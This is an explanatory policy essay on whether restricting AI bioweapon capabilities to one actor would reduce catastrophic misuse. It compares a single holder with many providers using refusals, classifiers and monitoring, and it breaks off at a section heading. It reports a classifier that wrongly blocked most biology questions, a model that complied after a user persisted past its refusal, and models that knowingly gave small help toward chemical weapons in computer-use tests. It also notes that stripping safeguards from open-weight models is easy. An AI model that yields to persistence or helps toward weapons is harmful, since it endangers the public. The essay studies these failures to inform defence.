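# Would restricting dangerous AI capabilities to one actor reduce the risk of catastrophic bioweapon misuse?

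## How AI could spread bioweapon capability, and what restricting it to one actor means

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, released to harm people. Very few people have ever been able to make one that could kill on a large scale, because the work takes training in several fields, laboratory skill, materials that are hard to get, and secrecy. AI systems might now supply part of the missing expertise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several large developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop such weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose use of the models could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News,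 *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

One response is to give a single company, state or international body exclusive use of the dangerous capability. This would be meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, meaning a deliberate biological attack that kills at least 100,000 people. Anyone who cannot get the capability cannot misuse it, so restricting access leaves fewer possible attackers. But it would also give the holder a power that nobody else can match, and take useful tools away from people who would have made vaccines with them.

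Sandbrink (2023) raised both worries in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, writing that exclusive access for particular actors could entrench social inequality and that indiscriminate access to a system able to coach non-experts towards a pandemic virus could be very dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the outcome depends on accountability and on whether anyone can contest the decisions of those in charge. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI adds to what an attacker could do anyway, how many people would try, how long one actor could keep the capability to itself, and how far that actor deserves trust.

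### The stages of an attack

A bioweapon attack has five broad stages. Someone must first want to cause mass death (intent). They then choose an agent and a method (planning), obtain the agent or what they need to make it (acquisition), grow, test and prepare it (production), and use it (release). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a similar chain that starts with a malicious intention, followed by an idea, biological data, a living organism and its dispersal.

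AI can supply information, and the five stages depend on information to very different degrees. Planning depends on it almost entirely. Much of the relevant material is already on the internet, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but a model lets a beginner find it faster and see how it fits together. Information helps less with acquisition, because a supplier still has to hand over the goods. Release takes some knowledge and a lot of physical work. Intent hardly depends on technical information, though Sandbrink raised the exception that if AI makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

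People argue mainly about the production stage, which draws on both written knowledge and tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and find hard to convey in writing. Sandbrink split tacit knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. A chatbot will do little for manual skills such as pipetting. It could help more with the small adjustments that experienced workers make but never write down, and with knowledge spread across several fields that no single specialist has. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose lead scientist failed at a crucial laboratory step despite having the written protocols. Sandbrink thought an AI assistant that could work out what had gone wrong might have helped him succeed. Further ahead, he expected AI systems that direct laboratory robots to reduce the need for manual skill as well, and to let a small group do work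 that once took a large team.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biology, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. A small step can still matter a lot when an attacker has to succeed at every one. In the simple model in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), an actor must pass a series of independent steps, and the chance of passing each rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, meaning money, skill and staff. Power follows a power law, so a few actors have a great deal and very many have little. When the chain is long, any attack probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

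An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk from weak actors grows as steps become easier. If one strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step and a thousand weak actors each have a 10% chance, then over five steps the strong actor has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of success, while the weak actors together can expect 1,000 × 0.1⁵, or 0.01, successes. If an AI system made three of the five steps trivial for everybody, the strong actor's chance would rise to about 81% and the weak actors' expected successes to about ten. The same multiplication also supports the case for guarding laboratories and materials rather than models, because no actor's overall chance can be higher than their chance at the hardest step. If AI leaves that step untouched, help with all the others can't raise the overall chance above that limit.

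AI's contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary resources. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, finds more uplift so far in digital tasks than in physical ones and describes how uplift varies by actor. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their own skill. Someone with basic university biology may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool what they learn. Insiders, who already work in a laboratory, can bypass many checks. States start from a high level and so gain less in proportion, but a small improvement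 to a large programme could do more damage than a large improvement in an amateur's abilities.

### More capable people, or more capable weapons

Much of the later debate goes back to a distinction in Sandbrink's 2023 paper between two kinds of AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text. They make existing knowledge easier to find and use, which increases the number of people capable of an attack. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, and predict or propose new molecules. A scientist might specify the shape a protein should have and get back candidate sequences, many of which will fail in testing. These tools mostly help people who already have expertise. Sandbrink argues that they increase the maximum possible harm, because a skilled group might one day use them to design a pathogen worse than anything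 in nature, or one predictable enough for a state to find it militarily attractive.

He compared the combinations in a grid. With neither kind of tool, most people cannot obtain biological agents and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone bring existing capabilities to more people, while design tools alone give the same few people greater capabilities. With both, more people can gain those greater capabilities.

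Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at a time when design tools could create only proteins with fairly simple functions. Chan and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. They also say that no published study has yet taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design through to laboratory validation. Language-model agents can now operate specialised biological software from plain-language instructions, combining the two kinds of tool as in the fourth square of Sandbrink's grid. However, Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps an inexpert user.

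Restricting the best language model to one actor would not give that actor control of biological design tools. Few organisations make leading language models, because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but design tools are far more scattered. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. It classed some of these as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues put the group at 23% of the leading tools, which means about eight of roughly thirteen potentially dangerous tools were fully open source.

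AI has the same two effects on cyberattacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, includes the assessment that AI is already lowering the barrier to entry for highly effective attacks. On skilled attackers, Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have become better at finding software vulnerabilities and that state-linked attackers use these systems in their operations.

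### Open-weight and closed models

Whether anyone can restrict an AI model depends on who has its parameters, or weights. These are the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

A closed model's parameters stay with its developer, and other people use the model by sending requests to the developer's service. The developer can therefore train the model to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous questions or answers, keep logs, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and modify it. Researchers with little money can study and adapt such models, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer cannot see what people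 do with their copies or recall them.

Built-in safeguards also don't last long against someone determined to remove them. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps, but a later user can train the model on some of it. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues recount that other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability at a prediction task involving a human virus.

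### Three things one actor could control

"Restricting a capability to one actor" can mean at least three policies. A government could limit who may develop the capability, who may hold the model's parameters, or who may use the model. People switch between these meanings when they argue, which obscures important differences between the policies.

Restricting AI development to one company does not in itself restrict misuse. Suppose a government licenses one company to build advanced AI and forbids everyone else to try, and the company sells subscriptions to the public. A would-be attacker can still buy one. Any protection comes from the company's refusals, classifiers and checks on customers, all of which it could have run with ten competitors in the market. The monopoly helps at the margin, because a person the company turns away has no rival service to try, and one set of logs may reveal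 a pattern that would look harmless if it were split across several firms. But a single flaw in the company's safeguards would affect the whole market.

Several companies could each develop the capability and reserve it for vetted users, meaning people or institutions whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This would restrict use but not development. Alternatively, one laboratory could have a monopoly on development and then publish the model's parameters, which would end the restriction on the day of release.

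| Arrangement | Who may develop | Who holds the parameters | Who may use the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed monopoly that serves the public | One company | That company | Any customer its safeguards let through |
| Several companies with vetted access | Several companies | Each company, for its own model | Vetted users |
| One laboratory that publishes its model | One laboratory | Anyone who downloads a copy | Anyone who can run a copy |
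| Single holder | One actor | The same actor | The same actor |

Only the last row describes a single holder in the strict sense, and it requires all three restrictions at once. If others are allowed to develop the capability, exclusive use ends when a second developer succeeds. It also ends when someone else runs a copy of the model's parameters, whether the copy was published or stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model parameters as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

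The holder of a general-purpose model can withhold its most dangerous biological functions while keeping the rest of the model public. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaProteo, a protein design tool that it offers only to selected researchers. Deciding which functions to withhold is difficult because a model that can explain why a virology experiment failed is useful to a vaccine laboratory, but the same ability could help someone develop a bioweapon.

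### Who might hold it, and compared with what

The most obvious candidate for the single actor is a company, because a company would probably have built the model. The natural alternative is several companies that each use refusals, classifiers and vetted access, so the case for one company depends on what exclusivity adds to good safeguards.

A state could hold the capability instead. It has legal force and, as Bengio and colleagues note, access to classified intelligence about threats that private developers lack. Alternatively, private companies could develop the capability with the state as regulator or partner. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is one such partnership. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind is looking to give it trusted access to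 its leading models. The government gains access to several companies' systems, which the companies still own. Restricting the capability to one state must also be compared with letting several states have it, since that state's rivals may not accept being left out.

An international body would, in principle, reduce some of that suspicion. But governments would first have to agree to create it, fund it and give up capabilities of their own. A realistic assessment would compare it with common rules for models that stay under national or private control.

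There are also alternatives to all three candidates that have no single holder. RAND (2026), published in August, sets out a strategy of nine measures meant to work together. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools. One widens the screening of products and customers for biological materials, including checks by companies that make DNA to order. Two detect misuse, and three deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and the ability to trace who was responsible. Guerra's stated aim is managed access, "not blanket prohibitions".

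The strategy also distinguishes between attackers by their resources, and any proposal for a single holder has to address this difference. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state programme can work around such barriers, so RAND would deter them through the costs of an attack and the odds of getting caught. Several of the nine measures are less effective if the United States acts alone. Exclusive control is even more fragile, because a single foreign developer outside the arrangement would be enough to end it.

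## The case for keeping dangerous capability with one actor

The argument for a single holder starts from the claim that some capabilities make mass killing easy. If many people have such a capability, a few of them will want to use it, and one success is a catastrophe even if everyone else behaves well. Supporters conclude that very few people can be allowed access, with a single holder as the limiting case.

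### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of the early steps. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

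Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways first. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

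Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment, "easy nukes", in which an atomic bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the easy method secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have left dismissed physicists guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

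Exclusive control fails in this story because the danger comes from a simple idea that needs only common materials. That makes the story hard to use as an argument for exclusive control. An advanced AI model is easier to guard, at least at first, because few organisations can afford to make one.

Bostrom extends the same thought experiment to biology. If five semi-skilled people needed a whole year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. An attack that can do more damage threatens the world even if it is harder to carry out. On this view, an AI system would be dangerous if it brought bioweapons within reach of a small and fairly competent group, even if they remained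 too hard for most people to make.

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to do this and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that technology is already pushing the world in this direction. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that policy built around extreme and very unlikely cases would turn out badly. Bostrom's paper doesn't really answer the first point, because he treats the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable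 to be confident it is false.

Bostrom's catastrophe is also much larger than the one at issue here. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now roughly 1.2 billion people, about 12,000 times the 100,000 deaths that count as catastrophic misuse. The smaller disaster may not justify the extraordinary measures that make sense against the larger one.

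### What would make such a world safe

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, greatly improving policing, and greatly strengthening global governance. He has little hope for a general halt to technological development, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, but he would slow particularly dangerous research and speed up protective work.

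He doesn't expect much from changing motives either, because nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. It might take one, or hundreds. Because that uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, he estimates that halving the number of willing people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The same logic applies to reducing how many willing people can get the technology. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, halving that number lowers the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points, while a tenfold cut lowers it by 20. Limits on access would therefore have to be drastic to reduce the risk much.

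The remaining options are policing and governance. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a system of highly effective policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers intervene when it flags something. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would also require strong global governance, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

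None of these remedies gives the capability to a single holder, although Bostrom comes close to that idea in a few places. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. He imagines a global institution that keeps some nuclear weapons after all states have given theirs up. He also notes that, purely to avoid devastation, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. He explicitly leaves open whether any of this would be good overall and warns that a world government could become a single point of failure.

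Supporters of a single holder can still draw a strong argument from his paper. Once a dangerous capability has spread, the only general protection he finds is to watch almost everybody almost all the time. Guarding one organisation before the capability spreads would be much less intrusive than monitoring eight billion people afterwards.

### How risk grows with the number of users

A short calculation shows why supporters care so much about numbers. Suppose that n actors have the capability and that each, independently of the others, has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p set at 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, the results are:

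| Actors with access | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |

Even if each actor has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, with 10,000 such actors a disaster is more likely than not that year.

The table supports limiting the capability to a few actors much more strongly than limiting it to exactly one. Going from 10,000 actors to 100 cuts yearly risk by about 62 percentage points, and going from 100 to one cuts it by about one more. That last percentage point still matters if the disaster is big enough. Removing it would save an average of about 1,000 lives a year if the disaster would kill 100,000 people, and about ten million a year if it would kill a billion.

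The value of p is invented, and it is high compared with Bostrom's own guess. If one person in a million is willing, and every willing person who gets access succeeds within a year, then p is 0.0001% per user. Reaching a yearly risk of 63% would then take a million users rather than 10,000. Popular chatbots have far more users than that, but most willing people would fail, so the real p should be even lower.

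The assumption that the actors' risks are independent is also doubtful, because some of the uncertainty is the same for everyone. If AI advice does not get people through the laboratory work, it will fail for all 10,000 users. Suppose there is an even chance that the capability is useless to attackers and an even chance that p is 0.02%. The average p is still 0.01%, so the risk from one actor stays the same, but the yearly risk from 10,000 actors drops from 63% to 43%. If all the actors succeeded or failed together, 10,000 of them would be no more likely to produce a disaster than one, though that disaster might involve many attacks at once. Attackers can also inspire one another. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give many other people the idea, which would raise the chance of a second.

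The least realistic assumption is that p is equal for everyone, and it contradicts the idea of an apocalyptic residual. Most people with access would never attack anyone, and a handful might be very dangerous. Suppose ten people out of 10,000 each have a 10% yearly chance of causing a disaster and the rest have none. The total risk is about 65%, close to the figure in the table, but different measures would reduce it. Removing half of the 10,000 users at random would leave a risk of about 40%. Identifying and removing nine of the dangerous ten would leave 10%, with 9,991 people still able to use the tool. If nobody can tell who the dangerous people are, supporters of a single holder can reasonably reply that cutting the number of users is the only method left.

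The single holder might also have a different p from an ordinary user, since states have resources and motives that ordinary users lack. A holder with a p of 1% a year would be as dangerous as the 100 actors in the table combined.

If a single holder has 100 employees who can each use the capability alone, its risk is closer to the second row of the table than the first. Bostrom gives two nuclear examples of control extending beyond one person. During part of the Cold War, by one account, the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command, and in the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. However, a single organisation can impose internal controls that scattered users could not. If every use required two of those 100 employees to act together, and their intentions were independent,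 there would be 4,950 possible pairs, each with a one-in-100-million chance of containing two people who would both cause a disaster that year. The total risk would be about 0.005%, lower than the risk from one person acting alone.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

Giving a dangerous capability to more actors can also increase the danger when none of them wants to hurt anyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning actors who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each actor makes its own estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, a single over-optimistic actor is enough to cause the harm, and adding actors makes it more likely that at least one will misjudge the step. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

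In one hypothetical example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

The same formula applies, but p is now the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In the paper's model, each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, a clearly bad step, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking it good. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

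Publishing an AI model's parameters fits this pattern well, since one developer can decide to do it alone and nobody can reverse it. If ten developers had equally dangerous models and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would make that mistake, compared with 10% for a single developer.

Giving the decision to one actor removes the bias that arises when many actors decide independently, known as the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide. The rule removes the bias but offers no protection if that person has poor judgement. In their model, a majority vote does better and comes close to the result that perfectly informed actors would achieve. The curse therefore supports joint decisions by several developers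 as much as it supports a monopoly. If all the developers rely on the same flawed safety test, their errors are no longer independent and neither arrangement helps much.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a good decision. The paper's example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An international holder that needed unanimous consent to release a protective biological tool could withhold it because one member was too pessimistic.

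Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to defer to others. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with the same clearance. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that independent action may have corrected for an excessive respect for authority. That seems right, but a record of mostly good outcomes is weak evidence about an action whose worst result would be a pandemic.

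### A few holders instead of one

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept nearly all of these premises but reject a monopoly. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI could guide groups like Aum Shinrikyo towards far deadlier attacks, and that attackers have the advantage in biology because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They recommend limiting access to technologies that favour attackers and could cause catastrophe.

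Their strategy combines deterrence between rival states, competitiveness, and nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to further actors. The nonproliferation part has three components of its own:

- **Compute security** keeps advanced AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips and the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records placed them, and the chips themselves could report their location.
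- **Information security** protects model parameters and research ideas from theft and leaks. The authors also want states to agree not to allow the release of open-weight models with the abilities of an expert virologist.
- **AI security** covers refusals, classifiers and vetted access for people such as virologists.

All three are meant to keep weapons-related capability from terrorists and rogue states, and assume that several companies and several major powers will have advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to protect model parameters from the most capable states, because doing so could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely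 than a superpower to build a bioweapon.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects what it calls the "Monopoly Strategy", in which one country tries to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at almost all mental tasks) before its rivals. The project would need a huge facility that satellites could see and missiles could hit. Rival states would have strong reason to sabotage it, since its success would leave them at the owner's mercy. The paper predicts that this threat of sabotage will deter attempts at a monopoly, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. If this is right, trying to prevent terrorism by giving one country sole control could cause a conflict between great powers.

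### Who proposes exclusive development

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for one international developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train AI models using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs everywhere else, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, and share the benefits among its members.

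Misuse is a secondary concern in this plan. Hausenloy and colleagues mainly want to prevent people from losing control of a very capable AI system, and they think checking for that danger after training is too late. They mention biological weapons only as a comparison, to show that governments can regulate a hazard before anyone has built it. When discussing security, they cite malicious actors as a reason to guard the facility well.

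Because the plan was designed for a different purpose, it leaves gaps in preventing bioweapons. It allows specialised AI systems to continue. Its examples, such as medical imaging, are fairly harmless, but many biological design tools are also specialised systems. According to the plan, models below its threshold could be misused, but they act under human supervision and are largely controllable. That supervision helps when the danger comes from the AI itself, but not when the supervisor is the attacker.

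The plan's approach to sharing results would suit biosecurity better. The consortium would check scientific results for safety and then share them with its members, but would not have to share the systems that produced them. A single holder could likewise share vaccine designs but keep the tool that designed them, although its staff would then choose which diseases to work on. The proposal acknowledges that one institution may do research less efficiently than many, and suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. It does not address whether states would agree to the plan.

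*Taking control* (2023) also calls for such a consortium. The consortium would have an "exclusive mandate" for critical frontier research, under the kind of security states use for military secrets, and a global cap on computing power would limit everyone else. The proposal is meant to address the risk of human extinction from advanced AI.

Plans for a single national project have a different motive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. By their account, the government would use emergency production powers to direct AI chips to the project, aiming for a strategic monopoly. They are critics of the plan, but its main motive seems to be competition with China, and their summary of it doesn't mention keeping bioweapons from terrorists.

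The people who have called for exclusive development mostly want it for reasons other than bioweapons. RAND's strategy, which addresses biological threats directly, doesn't restrict the capability to one actor. This doesn't refute the argument that fewer actors with the capability means less risk of misuse, because exclusive development could reduce bioweapon risk even if its proponents want it for other reasons.

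### A monopoly that buys time

A more modest version of the argument is that exclusive control could help even if it were temporary. Bostrom observes that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and expertise, so only a small, identifiable group might be able to use it for several years. Carefully screening those people would reduce the risk during that period, and other protections could be ready by the time the technology became easy to use. He also says that even if every harmful technology will eventually arrive, slowing dangerous research can help by allowing protective technologies to arrive first.

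Supporters of stronger controls also accept that those controls may need replacing. Hausenloy and colleagues expect a limit on computing power to work in the short term, but say governments would have to lower it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff they describe between rival AI powers to last for decades.

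The benefit of a temporary monopoly depends on how much defences improve while it lasts. Suppose one actor holds a capability for three years and then 10,000 actors get it, each with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a disaster. By the earlier formula, if nothing else has changed, the yearly risk jumps to 63% in the fourth year and the monopoly has only postponed the problem. If better outbreak detection, air filtration and vaccines have cut each actor's chance of causing a disaster to 0.001%, the yearly risk after release is about 10%, which is still alarming. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, and she would use it to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to stop the spread.

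The nuclear precedent suggests that one actor's monopoly could be short. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. But Bostrom notes that the project had spies in it, that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did, and that without espionage the Soviets would have needed only another year or two.

A short monopoly also has to start early. Bostrom warns that international agreements can take decades, while the time between seeing a danger and needing protection from it might be hours or days. An international body is therefore unlikely to be the first holder. The developer that first creates a dangerous capability is already its only holder, without a treaty or a new institution, so a temporary monopoly would probably begin with that company deciding not to release the capability.

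## The case for many providers with refusals and vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that decision in 2026, and neither kept its models' biological abilities entirely to itself. Each sells general models that refuse or block much dangerous biology, and lets selected scientists do more. People who favour this approach disagree with the argument for a single holder because they want to limit unsupervised dangerous use, and don't mind if the model is widely available. They argue that a customer who asks for help with a weapon and gets nothing useful adds no risk, however capable the model is.

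In the earlier example, cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 100 lowered the yearly risk of a disaster from about 63% to about 1%. Safeguards that stop 99% of the disasters those 10,000 people would otherwise cause lower the risk about as much, without taking the model away from 9,900 people. Safeguards that stop 90% leave a yearly risk of 9.5%. The case for many providers therefore depends on how often the safeguards fail, and companies publish little about that.

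With several developers, a vaccine laboratory that one company wrongly turns away can apply to another, and governments do not have to stop all but one developer from building the technology.

### Training data and refusals

A developer can start by removing hazardous material from the model's training data. If this works, no prompt can extract what the model never learned, even from a private copy. But further training can undo this protection, as it partly did with the genome model Evo 2.

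Filtering also does little to reduce general ability. A model that reasons well can work from documents that a user supplies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, can help with dangerous biology even when those answers contain little about the subject. This finding did not come from a test of data filtering, but it suggests that a model can keep a lot of relevant skill after one subject is removed from its training data.

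Filtering virology out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vetted vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second version. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that experts worry about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. A narrower filter that removed only this kind of data would probably leave most biologists unaffected.

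Refusals, the next layer, work best against people who say plainly what they want. In one of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian user wanted malware, and Claude refused 90% of the openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when no single request looked harmful. In a surveillance case, Claude refused at first but complied when the user kept asking. Neither case involved biology, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often Claude refuses questions about bioweapons.

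Refusals can also weaken when a model does more than chat. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 easier to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. In some of these tests, the models knowingly gave a little help towards chemical weapons.

Refusals hinder legitimate researchers because the model has little information beyond the conversation. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question, so a model that refuses the attacker will often refuse the researcher too.

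### Classifiers and false alarms

A user who persuades the model to help still has to get past the classifier. If refusals and the classifier each missed 10% of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, only 1% would get through both. Their failures may not be independent, because a dangerous request that looks like ordinary vaccine research may pass both.

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much a strict classifier can limit a model's usefulness. Anthropic's assessments indicated that the model could give someone developing a bioweapon help unavailable anywhere else, so the company launched it with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier blocks a question, a less capable Claude model answers instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

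*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms from its biology classifier because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions were switched to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic expected the change to help doctors and people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. But Fable 5 still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

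The 85% is not the share of harmless questions that the classifier still blocks. Anthropic doesn't report that figure, or the share of dangerous questions that the classifier misses. It says only that it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. An outsider can't tell from this whether the classifier stops 90% of dangerous requests or 99.9%.

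Both of a classifier's error rates, for missed dangerous requests and for wrongly blocked harmless ones, matter because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten of a million biology questions come from someone working on a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop nine or ten of the dangerous questions, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. The company could hardly treat everyone it blocked as a suspect. Even if the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless questions, it would block about a hundred of them for every dangerous one.

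### Monitoring and bans

Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over time, which can reveal a purpose that no single question would. It also limits how many times someone can try to get past refusals. If each harmful request independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans that user after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

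Most of that benefit disappears if the user can open another account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, while an earlier edition (2026) lists 1.45 million for the six months before. These totals cover every kind of violation, not only biology. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection, or banned users returning under new names. Returning users probably explain some of it. Anthropic's misuse report describes an operation linked to the Chinese company Alibaba that used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first.

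Monitoring reduces researchers' privacy somewhat, because an AI provider has to keep records in order to review them. A drug company may not want the provider to hold its unpublished results. But a provider that keeps no records can't investigate past use, and Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology needs at least basic record-keeping.

### Checking people and institutions

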